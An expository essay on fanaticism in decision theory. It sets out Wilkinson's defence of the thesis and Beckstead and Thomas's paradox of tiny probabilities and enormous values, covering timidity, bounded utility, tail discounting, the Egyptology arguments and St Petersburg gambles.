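# Fanaticism in decision theory: the arguments of Hayden Wilkinson, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas

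## What fanaticism is, and why it is hard to avoid

Fanaticism, in decision theory, is the thesis that a chance of a large enough good, however tiny the chance, is better than the certainty of any modest good. Decision theory studies how to choose under uncertainty. Its most common rule, maximising expected value, implies fanaticism whenever there is no limit to how good things can get. Many people find the thesis absurd. Two papers set out most of the recent argument. Hayden Wilkinson, in *In defense of fanaticism* (2020, published in *Ethics* in 2022), argues that rejecting the thesis is worse than accepting it. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023), agree that rejecting it has drawbacks, but they think accepting it does too, and they endorse neither.

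### The devil's deals

Beckstead and Thomas begin with a story in which God tells a dying person that there is no afterlife, but gives them a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to trade it for a ticket that gives 10 happy years with probability 0.999, and the person accepts. The devil keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999, and the person keeps accepting. After an hour and 50,000 trades, the ticket almost certainly does not work, and the person dies that night.

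| Trades made | Happy years on the ticket | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | about 0.998 |
| 693 | 10^693 | about 1 in 2 |
| 6,905 | 10^6,905 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade looks good on its own, since it would seem timid to turn down ten times as much life to avoid a 0.1% cut in the odds. But taking all the trades means swapping a sure year of life for practically nothing, which seems reckless.

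The story first appeared in Beckstead's doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), which used 10,000 trades, each multiplying the chance by 0.9999, and put the final chance at about one in 20,000. The dying person would in fact still have a 37% chance, since the thesis's figure corresponds to a factor of 0.999. The error doesn't affect the paradox, which requires only that the payoffs grow fast enough and the probability falls gradually towards zero.

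It does not depend on years of life either. Someone might think that extra years lose their worth after the first few thousand, perhaps because of boredom. In Francis's *Summary* of the joint paper, each ticket therefore saves ten times as many lives as the last. Each ticket then makes the expected number of lives saved almost ten times larger, and it is much harder to say that the later lives have stopped mattering.

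### Definitions

A prospect, which Wilkinson calls a lottery, is an option described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. Its expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, so a 50% chance of saving ten lives has an expected value of five lives. According to expected value theory, one prospect is better than another exactly when its expected value is higher. Totalism is a view about outcomes rather than risk. It holds that an outcome's value is the total value of all the lives it contains, and that this total has no upper limit.

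Fanaticism is the claim that for any finite value v and any probability ε above zero, there is some finite value V so large that getting V with probability ε, and 0 otherwise, is better than getting v for sure. Because the probability is fixed before the prize is chosen, a fanatic may still turn down any particular long shot if its prize is too small. Beckstead imagines a shop where $20 buys either a million extra years of life, with a 1% failure rate, or a product that works half the time and whose label is too faded to show how many zeros follow the first million. A fanatical customer would ask the shopkeeper about the zeros, but a customer for whom a million years is already about as good as life can get would have no reason to ask.

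Beckstead and Thomas call nearly the same thesis recklessness, because other writers have used "fanaticism" for an obsession with infinite payoffs. Wilkinson's version is slightly stronger. It applies wherever the differences between outcomes stand in the right proportion, even if the outcome marked "0" is a world full of happy people. Both versions concern which prospect is better. Wilkinson's earlier forum post with a draft of his introduction, *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that’s a good thing*, was instead about what we are rationally required to choose, which is a further step. Beckstead and Thomas do not commit themselves to that step, though they think one often ought to choose the best prospect.

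Timidity is the view that a slight fall in the probability of a payoff sometimes outweighs any increase in its size. Because a critic could always object that a fall was too big to count as slight, Beckstead and Thomas let anyone choose a standard of closeness, a rule for which probabilities count as close together. The rule must be symmetric, and for any given probability it must count everything within some small interval around it as close. A theory is timid if, for every such standard, there are a finite payoff x and two close probabilities p > q such that, for every finite payoff y, x with probability p is no worse than y with probability q.

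Non-transitivity is the denial of transitivity: A is better than B, B is better than C, and A is still not better than C.

### Why every theory has one of the three features

Take any theory that is neither timid nor non-transitive. The proof shows that it must be fanatical.

1. Since the theory is not timid, there is a standard of closeness by which a slight fall in probability never defeats a large enough increase in payoff. For any payoff x and any close probabilities p > q, some finite y makes "y with probability q" better than "x with probability p".
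2. Pick any finite payoff x₀ for sure, and any target probability ε, as small as you like.
3. Walk down from 1 to ε in finitely many steps, each of them slight by that standard. If a 0.1% cut counts as slight, enough cuts of that size will get below any positive number, and the last one can be trimmed to land on ε.
4. At each step choose a payoff large enough to make the new prospect better than the one before. This gives payoffs x₁, x₂, and so on up to some finite xₙ, which comes with probability ε.
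5. By transitivity, xₙ with probability ε is better than x₀ for sure. Since x₀ and ε were arbitrary, the theory is fanatical.

The third step requires that slight cuts can take the probability past any threshold along the way, not just ever closer to it as in Zeno's paradox. The definition of closeness ensures that they can, because everything in a small interval around the threshold counts as close to it. Once the probability has entered that interval, one slight cut can take it to the threshold and another can take it below.

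The proof does not assume expected value theory, that value can be expressed in numbers, or even that every two prospects can be compared. A theorist who declines to rank the devil's later tickets against the earlier ones is timid by this definition, because when two prospects are unranked, each is "no worse" than the other.

Larry Temkin and others have built many arguments of this shape, usually by trading the quality of a life against its length. In those arguments, one might suspect a hidden break between excellent lives and mediocre ones. The version that uses probability is harder to avoid, because probability has a well-understood scale with no natural line between high and low. This version also has a negative counterpart, in which the payoffs are years of suffering. A negatively timid person prefers a risk of far more suffering to a slightly more probable risk of far less. Beckstead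 and Thomas find this roughly as hard to believe as positive timidity, and think their arguments count, if anything, more strongly against it.

### Dyson's Wager and the continuum argument

Wilkinson starts with a choice between two charities for a $2,000 donation. One will spend the money on bednets against malaria and will certainly prevent one death. The other will spend it on speculative research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be everywhere in the far future of the universe. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that such computing might go on indefinitely if the universe has the right structure, which it probably does not. Suppose your donation has a tiny chance, say 1 in 10^100, of making the research succeed, and that success would create infinitely many blissful lives. Given totalism, expected value theory favours the research, and would do so even if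 the bednets saved a billion people.

The infinity makes the case vivid, but a large enough finite number of lives gives the same result. The case also does not depend on totalism. Averageism, the view that an outcome is as good as the average life in it, allows outcomes of unlimited value too, and one can build a similar wager for it by making a life longer or more blissful.

Pascal, Derek Parfit, Alan Hájek and others who have accepted such verdicts have mostly done so because they follow from expected value theory. That is a weak reply to anyone who sees the verdicts as a reason to reject the theory, so Wilkinson looks for arguments with weaker premises. The first is a version of the devil's deals that he credits to Beckstead. It starts with one life saved for certain, followed by 10^10 lives saved with probability 0.999999, then 10^(10^10) lives with probability 0.999999², and so on.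 After about 13.8 million steps the chance is below one in a million, and more steps bring it below any ε > 0. If each prospect is better than the last, then by transitivity a tiny chance of saving enough lives is better than saving one for certain, as fanaticism claims. In Harris's *Summary* of the paper, each trade instead lowers the chance by 0.00001 percentage points and makes the prize ten billion times larger, so after 9,999,999 trades the chance is only 0.00001%.

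Apart from transitivity, the argument has one premise, Minimal Trade-Offs. According to this premise, there is a fixed fraction r below 1 such that, for any value v and probability p, multiplying v by a large enough number makes up for cutting p to r × p. The fraction can be as close to 1 as you like. (The published statement reverses the two prospects, but the surrounding text makes the meaning clear.) Given transitivity and the assumption that a higher chance of the same good is never worse, the premise amounts to denying timidity.

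Wilkinson concedes that a critic can reject Minimal Trade-Offs without much difficulty. The critic may find it easier to believe that the premise is false than that fanaticism is true, and Wilkinson sees no obvious problem with this apart from the clash with intuition. There might be a threshold, perhaps a vague or unknown one, such that no prize with a probability below it is better than any prize with a probability above it. The critic needs to find only one trade in the series suspicious. This seems right about the continuum argument taken alone, since it leaves people to choose between two intuitions, and they will differ on which to give up. Wilkinson's case for fanaticism therefore rests mainly on further arguments about what else we must give up if we reject the premise.

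### Who holds what

Wilkinson accepts fanaticism, including in Dyson's Wager, and thinks expected value theory is more plausible because it implies this. When he wrote *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that’s a good thing*, he knew of no philosopher who had explicitly defended the thesis in print. Its opponents include Nick Bostrom, who used a fanatical verdict as a reductio; the eighteenth-century writers d'Alembert and Buffon, who proposed ignoring very small probabilities; and Kenneth Arrow, who wanted utility to have an upper bound.

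Wilkinson also lists Beckstead's thesis among the works that treat a weak form of fanaticism as a reductio of moral theories, which slightly overstates Beckstead's position. Beckstead used "fanaticism" only for the claim that any chance of an infinitely good outcome beats any chance of a finitely good one. He did count this claim against a theory, calling it implausible and the major drawback of recklessness, but he thought the alternatives also had serious drawbacks. He offered no solution and advised using different, mutually inconsistent principles in the cases where each gives sensible results.

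Beckstead and Thomas do not find a solution either. They call all three options "deeply unpalatable". They are not inclined to give up transitivity, but they grant that a reader might reasonably become more confident in doing so. This is because they raise new problems for fanaticism and timidity but none for non-transitivity. Most of their paper examines what a timid theory would look like and whether anyone could accept it.

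### Bounded utility

The most natural way to be timid, and the only way under expected value theory, is to put a ceiling on how valuable an outcome can be. If value has no ceiling, then for any payoff x and any probability p above zero, some payoff y is worth more than 1/p times as much as x, so a chance p of y has a higher expected value than a certainty of x. If value has a ceiling of, say, 100 units, the devil's trades stop being worthwhile once the ticket's payoff is worth 99.9 units, because the next payoff can be worth at most 100 units, and 100 × 0.999 is 99.9.

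One can put the ceiling on value itself. Bernard Williams gave the classic statement of this view for the length of a single life. Beckstead and Thomas find it less believable for other goods. On the usual understanding of utilitarianism, helping n people is n times as good as helping one, however large n is. Additional years of a bad life also do not seem less bad than earlier ones.

Expected utility theory ranks prospects by their expected utility, and it allows utility to rise more slowly than value. This is its standard account of risk aversion, and on this account bounded utility is an extreme aversion to risk. Ordinary risk aversion is not enough to avoid fanaticism. If utility grows as the logarithm of the number of years of life, the dying person stops trading with the devil after about a thousand deals. But the logarithm is unbounded, so the devil can make further deals worth accepting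 by making the prizes grow faster.

The objection specific to bounded scales involves a fair coin. Suppose that 10^10 happy years already come extremely close to the ceiling. Option A gives 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Option B gives 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The bounded scale ranks A above B, because multiplying the happy years by 10^70 adds less value than one second of misery takes away. This verdict is very strange, and it arises without the tiny probabilities that bounded scales were meant to handle.

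One could answer by setting the ceiling so high that no such choice will ever come up, but Beckstead notes that the higher the ceiling, the more of the long shots that made fanaticism look bad become worth taking again. The results are worse for suffering. If 10 trillion people suffering for a year is close to the bottom of the scale, then it is right to accept a coin toss in which heads makes 10^80 people suffer instead and tails gives one person two enjoyable days rather than one. A separate objection is that a ceiling makes present choices depend on how much good exists in distant places or in the past.

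### Risk-weighted expected utility

Many philosophers doubt that a curved utility scale captures caution. In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, utility measures how good outcomes are, and a separate risk function r, rising from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1, transforms the probabilities. For a cautious person, r gives extra weight to a prospect's worse outcomes. One could reasonably hope that this kind of caution blocks fanaticism even if utility has no upper bound.

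Weighting probabilities for risk does not avoid fanaticism. The risk-weighted value of getting y with probability p, and nothing otherwise, is r(p) × u(y), where u(y) is the utility of y. Suppose r(p) is p², which is quite cautious. A one-in-a-million chance then gets a weight of one in 10^12, so the prize must be worth more than 10^12 times the sure thing, rather than more than a million times. Some finite prize is still large enough unless utility is bounded. Beckstead and Thomas observe that caution can't explain the bound here, because r already accounts for caution. The bound has to be a claim about the value of outcomes, so the coin-toss objection returns. A risk-seeking r could cancel the strange verdict in that one case, but it would be far too risk-seeking in ordinary ones.

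Wilkinson mentions that a theory could still avoid fanaticism without bounded utility if r(p) were exactly zero for small enough p, because long shots would then add nothing to a gamble's value. Buchak's formal theory rules this out, since r must increase whenever p does, but the idea leads to a different kind of timid theory.

### Tail discounting

In 1714 Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. Bradley Monton, who defends the idea, named it Nicolausian discounting. The usual version ignores every outcome whose probability falls below a threshold, but this fails. Suppose you will get a random number of happy years between 0 and 1. Each exact number has probability zero, so you would ignore every outcome and have nothing left to evaluate. Or suppose you have a one-in-two chance of ten happy years. That outcome is above the threshold, but if you divide it into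 the many slightly different ways the ten years could go, each is improbable enough to be ignored.

Beckstead and Thomas repair the view before criticising it. Their version, tail discounting, depends on how extreme an outcome is within its prospect. Given a probability threshold, a payoff lies in the right tail if the chance of doing at least that well is below the threshold, and in the left tail if the chance of doing that badly or worse is below it. Tail discounting ranks prospects by their expected value given that the payoff is in neither tail, and uses the tails only to break ties. The ranking no longer depends on how finely the outcomes are described. In the coin toss, where no outcome is improbable, tail discounting ranks the 10^80 years higher, as expected value theory does.

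The problem now arises at the threshold. Suppose one prospect offers a chance of creating 10^80 lives that is one trillionth of a percent below the threshold, and another offers a chance of creating a single life that is two trillionths of a percent greater, and so just above it. The 10^80 lives are in a tail and the single life is not, so the first prospect is no better than the second. This goes well beyond ordinary timidity, in which some slight fall in probability outweighs any gain, because here every fall that crosses the threshold does, however small.

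The view also doesn't get rid of long shots. With a threshold of 0.00001 and no ceiling on value, a 0.000011 chance of a large enough finite prize is still better than any given finite good for sure. It is hard to see why anyone troubled by gambles just below the threshold should accept this one. Beckstead and Thomas allow that a vague threshold might help, since it is also vague which long shots are objectionable, but they do not develop the idea. They think the view is untenable for bad outcomes, because it implies that a probability just below the threshold of 10^80 miserable lives is no worse than a probability just above the threshold of one miserable life.

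## The case for fanaticism: what rejecting it costs

A critic of fanaticism can answer the continuum argument by refusing one of its trades. If bounded utility and tail discounting have strange implications, the critic can also hope for a better timid theory. Further arguments from Wilkinson, and from Beckstead and Thomas, leave the critic fewer replies because they apply to every transitive theory that rejects fanaticism. None of these arguments relies on expected value theory.

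### Scale Independence or extreme sensitivity

Wilkinson argues that critics of fanaticism face a dilemma over a principle he calls Scale Independence. Under this principle, if one prospect is at least as good as another, it remains so when you multiply every value in both by the same positive number. For example, someone who prefers saving one life for sure to a 90% chance of saving two should also prefer saving 1,000 for sure to a 90% chance of saving 2,000.

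If fanaticism is false, then there is some probability, say one in a million, and some sure good, say 1,000 lives saved, such that a gamble with that probability of winning is never better than the sure good, however large the prize.

The first is that a one-in-a-million chance of a large enough prize is better than some smaller sure good, such as saving one life. Multiplying all the values by 1,000 makes the prize larger but still finite, and the sure good becomes saving 1,000 lives. No one-in-a-million chance of a finite prize is better than that, so changing only the scale has changed the ranking, which violates Scale Independence.

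The other possibility is that a one-in-a-million chance of a prize, however large, is never better than any sure good, however small. In that case, any sequence of closely spaced probabilities from 1 down to one in a million must contain two neighbours such that no prize at the lower probability is better than any prize at the higher one. Otherwise, for each pair of neighbours, we could improve on some prize at the higher probability by trading it for a larger prize at the lower one. Scale Independence would let us scale the prizes in each trade up or down so that it began where the previous one ended, and the chain would lead from a sure good to a better one-in-a-million chance.

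The two probabilities can be as close together as you like, which makes the result very strange. If you have the higher probability of winning a prize worth 10^(10^10) units of value, you could either accept the slightly lower probability of winning it, or keep the higher probability and swap the prize for a barely perceptible good. On this horn of the dilemma, the first option is no better than the second.

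Bounded utility violates Scale Independence. Theories that ignore small probabilities can keep it, but they are sensitive to tiny differences in probability, as tail discounting is at its threshold. Wilkinson adds that this sensitivity causes practical trouble, since people can't measure probabilities precisely enough to know which side of such a threshold they fall on. A critic could reply that fanaticism is just as sensitive near zero, where raising a probability from zero to almost zero can greatly change the value of a prospect. Wilkinson thinks that the impossible and the possible differ in kind. Even if they do, people are no better at telling a probability of zero from one of 1 in 10^100 than at telling two neighbouring probabilities apart.

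Wilkinson gives two reasons for accepting Scale Independence. First, under totalism another life adds the same value however many lives there already are, whereas money or apples may be worth less to you the more you have. Second, totalism has no natural unit of value. Outcomes worth 1 and 2 on one scale are worth 1,000 and 2,000 on another, so a theory that treats large stakes differently from small ones must single out some amount as large, and nothing in totalism identifies such an amount.

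A defender of bounded utility can accept the first reason and still hold that the right attitude to risk depends on how much is at stake. The second reason is harder to dismiss, but it shows only that bounded utility requires a fact about risk that totalism does not provide, which seems untidy rather than absurd. Scale Independence also allows some caution. A utility scale that grows as the square root of value is cautious and satisfies Scale Independence, but it has no upper bound, so it is fanatical.

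### Small losses in unlikely payoffs

A defender of timidity might say that a slight fall in the probability of an enormous payoff still matters a lot, because so much was at stake to begin with. Beckstead and Thomas reply with a raffle in which drawing the golden ticket, which has a probability of 0.1, saves 1,000 lives. A timid theory might imply that this is no worse than a 0.099 probability of saving any number of lives, however large.

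Now suppose an improved mechanism saves 10,000 lives but fails 1% of the time, when it saves only 999. The next version saves 100,000 lives, or 998 if it fails. Each version saves ten times as many lives as the last with probability 0.099, and one life fewer with probability 0.001. After 1,000 improvements, the mechanism saves 10^1,003 lives with probability 0.099 and nobody otherwise. If each version is better than the last, transitivity makes this one better than the original.

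To disagree, the critic has to reject one of the improvements. But each improvement adds at least 9,000 lives in one case and loses a single life in the other, and the gain is 99 times as likely as the loss. This makes timidity harder to defend here than in the devil example, where every trade puts the whole payoff at risk.

### Lives in another galaxy

A ceiling on value makes present choices depend on how much good exists elsewhere. Beckstead and Thomas show that every timid theory has a version of this problem. Suppose we can create good lives in our own galaxy but can't affect any other. Creating a trillion times more lives, with a trillion times greater probability, seems obviously better whatever the other galaxies contain, but timidity implies that it sometimes isn't.

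The argument compares three prospects. The table gives the number of lives that each contains in three possible states of the world.

| Prospect | State with probability p | State with probability q | Any other state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | n | 0 | 0 |
| B | n | n | 0 |
| C | n + N | 0 | 0 |

Suppose B gives n lives with probability p + q, and C gives n + N lives with probability p, where q is less than a trillionth of p and N is a trillion times n. C has a very slightly lower probability than B and an enormously larger payoff. Timidity implies that, for some values of p, q and n, C is still not better than B.

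Now suppose the n lives that all three prospects contain with probability p are in another galaxy. Nothing we do affects them, so A is what we get if we do nothing. Choosing B creates n lives with probability q. Choosing C creates N lives with probability p, a trillion times more lives at more than a trillion times the probability. Yet C is not better than B, though it plainly would be without the distant lives.

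The critic might discount distant lives. Beckstead and Thomas reply that the best kinds of lives do not lose value with distance, and that it would be strange for unaffected lives to matter this much even if they were nearby. They allow that a modest dependence on unaffected things might be acceptable, but say this one is extreme.

The case is less decisive than it looks because the distant lives exist in exactly the state in which C succeeds, although our choice does not cause this. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2023) replaces the distant lives with a good event on the banks of the Nile. His version relies on Separability, the principle that adding the same unaffected prospect to two options, even an uncertain one, does not change their ranking. He concedes that full-strength Separability must be rejected because it contradicts other principles he is more confident in. He keeps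 a version for added prospects that are statistically independent of the options, but this does not cover the galaxy case. The verdict about the galaxies is still odd, but the critic does not violate a general principle that everyone else can keep.

### Ancient Egypt

Wilkinson's own arguments avoid this weakness by using a background that is independent of the choice. He adapts the Egyptology objection, which Jeff McMahan raised against averageism in 1981. Averageism has the seemingly absurd implication that whether it is good to have a child depends partly on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, because their lives count towards the average.

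Theories that reject fanaticism face a similar objection about risk. Its form depends on whether they accept Background Independence, the principle that adding the same value to every outcome of two prospects does not change their ranking.

Bounded utility scales usually violate this principle. Suppose the utility of a total value x is x/(x + 100), which approaches 1 as x grows. If there is no other value in the world, 100 units for sure has a utility of 0.5 and is better than an even chance of 300 units, which has an expected utility of 0.375. But if ancient Egypt contained 1,000 units of value, the gamble is better, because it has an expected utility of about 0.919, while the sure option gives a total of 1,100 and a utility of about 0.917. Someone choosing between these options today would therefore need to know how much value ancient Egypt contained.

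Other theories keep Background Independence. Tail discounting, for instance, does so because adding a constant to every outcome does not change which outcomes count as extreme. The facts about Egypt then make no difference to the ranking, but uncertainty about Egypt still does. Wilkinson shows the effect of uncertainty using Stochastic Dominance, the principle that one prospect is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some.

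Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, illustrates the principle with a coin toss. One ticket pays $1 on heads, and another pays $2 on tails. The tickets are equally likely to pay at least $1, but only the tails ticket can pay $2, so it is better, even though it would do worse if the coin landed heads. Tarsney knows of no widely discussed theory of rational choice in philosophy or economics that violates the principle, which is much weaker than expected value theory because it allows a wide range of attitudes to risk.

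### How uncertainty about the past changes the ranking

Suppose a safe option gives a value of 1 for certain, and a risky option gives 10,000 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. Neither stochastically dominates the other, because the safe option is more likely to give at least 1, but only the risky option can give more than 1. Tail discounting with a threshold of 0.02 ignores the 0.01 chance of 10,000, so it ranks the safe option higher.

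The total also includes the value of everything that happened in ancient Egypt, which is unknown and independent of the choice. Suppose this value follows a Cauchy distribution centred on 0 with a scale of 100. This distribution has a single peak, like a normal distribution, but much heavier tails. Half of the probability lies within 100 units of the centre.

| Total value | Chance of at least this much: risky | Chance of at least this much: safe |
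|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 0.9686 | 0.9683 |
| 0 | 0.5050 | 0.5032 |
| 1 | 0.5018 | 0.5000 |
| 1,000 | 0.0414 | 0.0318 |

The risky option gives a better chance of a total of at least 0. The safe option's single unit raises that chance by about 0.0032, the probability that the background value lies between −1 and 0. The risky option's prize would raise it by about 0.497, the probability that the background value lies between −10,000 and 0, and multiplying by the 0.01 chance of winning gives about 0.0050. The risky option also gives a better chance of reaching any other total, because the background distribution is so wide, and its tails fall so slowly, that any one-unit interval contains less than a hundredth of the probability in the 10,000-unit interval ending at the same point.

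The risky option therefore stochastically dominates the safe one. Any theory that ranks prospects by their total value and accepts Stochastic Dominance, including tail discounting, must now rank the risky option higher. Plain expected value theory cannot rank the two options, because a Cauchy distribution has no mean, so neither total has an expected value.

The result does not depend on the background lacking a mean. In *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018), Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz proved that whenever one prospect has a higher finite expected value than another, some independent background makes it stochastically dominant. For prospects like these two, with finitely many outcomes, the background can have a finite mean and variance, and can be very close to a normal distribution as long as its tails are heavier. For a bet that wins $12 or loses $10 on a coin toss, they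 describe a suitable background with a standard deviation of $3,525, in which a normal distribution has 99% of the weight.

Tarsney, who discovered the effect independently, shows that it requires little background uncertainty when the gambles are ordinary. An option that causes one death with probability 0.5 and saves two lives with probability p has a higher expected value than doing nothing if p is above 0.25. Suppose the background value has exponential tails, which are heavier than a normal distribution's, and a 95% chance of lying within 500 lives of its centre. The option then stochastically dominates doing nothing if p is above about 0.2523.

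Long shots need far more background uncertainty. Tarsney proves that dominance eventually disappears if the background stays fixed while the probability of a prize shrinks and the prize grows in proportion. In Wilkinson's argument, a Cauchy background is wide enough if its scale is at least the sure value divided by the probability of the prize, which is 100 in the example. With one life at stake and a probability of 1 in 10^100, the formula gives a scale of 10^100 lives, and nobody is that uncertain about ancient Egypt. Wilkinson grants that we may know enough about Egypt to avoid the problem in practice. His objection requires only that someone could have such uncertainty, and that it would be absurd for it to settle the ranking.

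Tarsney proposes instead that an option is permissible exactly when no other option stochastically dominates it. Given realistic uncertainty about how much value the world contains, this rule would require people to take many ordinary gambles with higher expected value, but would let them decline the most extreme long shots. He accepts that such background uncertainty can affect what we ought to do, though he grants that this seems implausible at first.

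### The Indus Valley

People often choose differently when they know less, so it is not always strange for ignorance to affect which option is better. Wilkinson's Indology objection is meant to show that this case is worse. Indology is the study of the history and culture of India, including the Indus Valley civilisation, which lasted from about 3300 to 1300 BCE. Archaeologists know less about that civilisation than about ancient Egypt, so there is more left to discover.

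Suppose the Cauchy distribution now describes the value of what happened in the Indus Valley, and years of research would reveal the exact figure. Someone who accepts tail discounting with a threshold of 0.02 must rank the risky option higher today. If the figure turned out to be 0, she would compare 1 for sure with a 99% chance of 0, ignore the prize, and rank the safe option higher. If it turned out to be −300, she would compare −299 with −300 and again rank the safe option higher. She knows in advance that every possible discovery would reverse her ranking, but she can't reverse it until she has done the research.

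This violates Negative Reflection, the principle that if A would not be better than B whatever you learned in answer to some question, then A is not better than B now. Negative Reflection, Background Independence and Stochastic Dominance together imply fanaticism. Suppose that, at some tiny probability, no prize is large enough to make the risky option better than the safe one. By Background Independence, this would still be true after any discovery about the Indus Valley. By Negative Reflection, it must then be true before the discovery too. But for a large enough prize and a wide enough background, Stochastic Dominance makes the risky option better before the discovery, which is a contradiction.

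Expected utility theory with a bounded scale escapes this argument by denying Background Independence. On this view, if the risky option is better while the past is uncertain, that is because it would be better given some possible pasts. The theory therefore faces the more severe form of the Egyptology objection, in which the ranking depends on what the past was actually like. Defenders of bounded utility may feel that they already committed to this when they accepted a ceiling. The Indology objection is a bigger problem for people who hoped to avoid fanaticism by ignoring small probabilities while keeping the past irrelevant. In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Jeffrey Sanford Russell (2021) finds neither this argument nor the one about distant galaxies persuasive.

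The premises also imply much more than fanaticism. Wilkinson notes in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* that Stochastic Dominance and the independent version of Separability imply almost all the verdicts of expected value theory, and the same reasoning applies to the premises of the Indology argument. They imply, for example, that a 51% chance of 2 units of value is better than 1 unit for sure. Anyone who thinks it is reasonable to prefer the sure unit must therefore reject one of the premises, even though this choice involves no tiny probabilities.

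## The case against fanaticism: infinite gambles and conflicting principles

The problems with rejecting fanaticism may not settle the matter, because accepting it could create problems just as serious. Some objections to fanaticism rest on intuition or on how short our lives are. Beckstead and Thomas, as well as Russell, go further by showing that it conflicts with principles that seem about as secure as the ones its defenders rely on.

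### Intuition and living only once

Wilkinson suspects that the most persuasive objection is the simplest one, that fanaticism is too absurd to be true. He replies that people's intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study he cites, jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false positive was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in 1,000,000. He concludes that we should give little weight to our discomfort with fanatical gambles.

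This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. Treating a 1% risk as no risk is clearly a mistake, but it doesn't follow that it is also a mistake to treat a chance of 1 in 10^100 as nothing. Distrust of intuitions about tiny probabilities also applies to Minimal Trade-Offs, since the later steps of the continuum argument rely on them.

Kowalczyk, in *Saving Fanaticism*, explains the discomfort more charitably. Suppose a reliable expert tells you that a small donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives, which is 1.25 lives in expectation. If the expert's margin of error is 1 in 100 quadrillion, the expected number of lives saved could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25. You should then be quite unsure that donating is better than saving one life for certain, even if fanaticism is true. On this account, it is reasonable to hesitate over particular long shots, but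 this hesitation is not evidence against fanaticism as a general thesis.

A standard argument for maximising expected value is that if you face the same gamble many times, your average result will almost certainly be close to its expected value. Bradley Monton objects that we live only once, and not for long enough to expect very long shots to succeed. Wilkinson grants that this has some force when people choose for their own benefit. He replies that in moral decisions, countless people's choices together determine how well the world goes, and if enough of them take fanatical gambles, some will succeed.

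He doesn't think this reply is decisive, and his own example suggests a limit to it. The averaging argument assumes that the gambles succeed or fail independently, but in Dyson's Wager, all donations to positronium research fail together if the universe has the wrong structure.

### A gamble better than all its outcomes

The St Petersburg gamble gives a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Each possible payoff adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite, so expected value theory seems to rank the gamble above every payoff it could give. Beckstead and Thomas show that the problem is not peculiar to expected value theory. Any fanatical theory lets us build a generalized St Petersburg gamble:

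1. Start with any payoff x₀. By fanaticism, some payoff x₁ is so large that a 1/2 chance of it is better than x₀ for sure.
2. Some payoff x₂ is so large that a 1/4 chance of it is better than x₁ for sure, some x₃ is so large that a 1/8 chance of it is better than x₂ for sure, and so on.
3. The gamble gives x₁ with probability 1/2, x₂ with probability 1/4, x₃ with probability 1/8, and so on through the whole sequence.

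The table shows payoffs that would work under expected value theory, starting from x₀ = 1. Other fanatical theories may need larger ones.

| Chance | Payoff | Expected value of this chance alone | Previous payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 20 | 5 | 4 |
| 1/8 | 200 | 25 | 20 |
| 1/16 | 4,000 | 250 | 200 |

The whole gamble is at least as good as a 1/8 chance of 200 and nothing otherwise, because it yields 200 in the same case and something in every other case. That 1/8 chance is better than 20 for sure, so by transitivity the gamble is too. The same reasoning works at every row, so the gamble is better than each of its possible outcomes.

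This brings two principles into conflict. The comparison with the 1/8 chance relied on outcome-outcome dominance: if A would turn out at least as well as B no matter what happens, then A is at least as good as B. According to prospect-outcome dominance, if A is better than every possible outcome of B, then A is better than B. If A and B are both the generalized gamble, then the gamble is better than itself, which is impossible.

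A fanatic who accepts transitivity must therefore reject one of the two principles. Beckstead and Thomas find both compelling, but they find outcome-outcome dominance more so. Still, giving up the other principle is strange. Suppose you have a ticket for one generalized gamble and a friend has a ticket for another, independent one with the same payoffs. Whatever your ticket pays, you will wish you could swap your winnings for your friend's unplayed ticket. Yet before yours is played, you can't conclude that your friend's ticket is better. Bounded utility and tail discounting do not have this problem.

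Fanatics who rely on the Indology argument cannot easily dismiss gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes as unrealistic. As Russell notes, that argument itself uses a case in which the value of what happened in the Indus Valley has infinitely many possible levels.

### Infinity obsession

Beckstead and Thomas use the term "infinity obsession" for the view that any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, is better than any finite payoff for sure. Fanaticism, as defined, concerns only finite payoffs, but it leads to infinity obsession with very little help. Compare three prospects:

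- A gives an infinite payoff with some tiny probability p, and nothing otherwise.
- B gives a finite payoff y with the same probability p, and nothing otherwise.
- C gives a finite payoff x for sure.

By fanaticism, B is better than C if y is large enough. An infinite payoff is better than y, so A is at least as good as B by outcome-outcome dominance. By transitivity, A is better than C.

The conclusion is more extreme than fanaticism, under which you can still turn down a particular finite prize if the chance of winning it is too low. When the prize is infinite, no chance above zero is low enough to justify turning it down.

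The problem gets worse on a slightly stronger assumption, because then any increase in the chance of an infinite payoff, however small, outweighs any finite good. The assumption is that if one prospect is as good as another in some cases and better in the rest, it is better overall. Suppose prospect A gives an infinite payoff with probability 0.002 and nothing otherwise, while prospect B gives the same infinite payoff with probability 0.001 and an enormous finite payoff otherwise. Suppose too that A gives the infinite payoff whenever B does. In those cases they are equally good. In all other cases, A still has about a 0.1% chance of the infinite payoff, while B gives only a finite one, so infinity obsession favours A. A is therefore better overall, however large B's finite payoff is.

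By a similar argument, even the smallest chance of playing a generalized St Petersburg gamble beats every guaranteed finite payoff. All the payoffs in that gamble are finite, so denying that infinite payoffs are possible would not be enough to avoid this kind of result.

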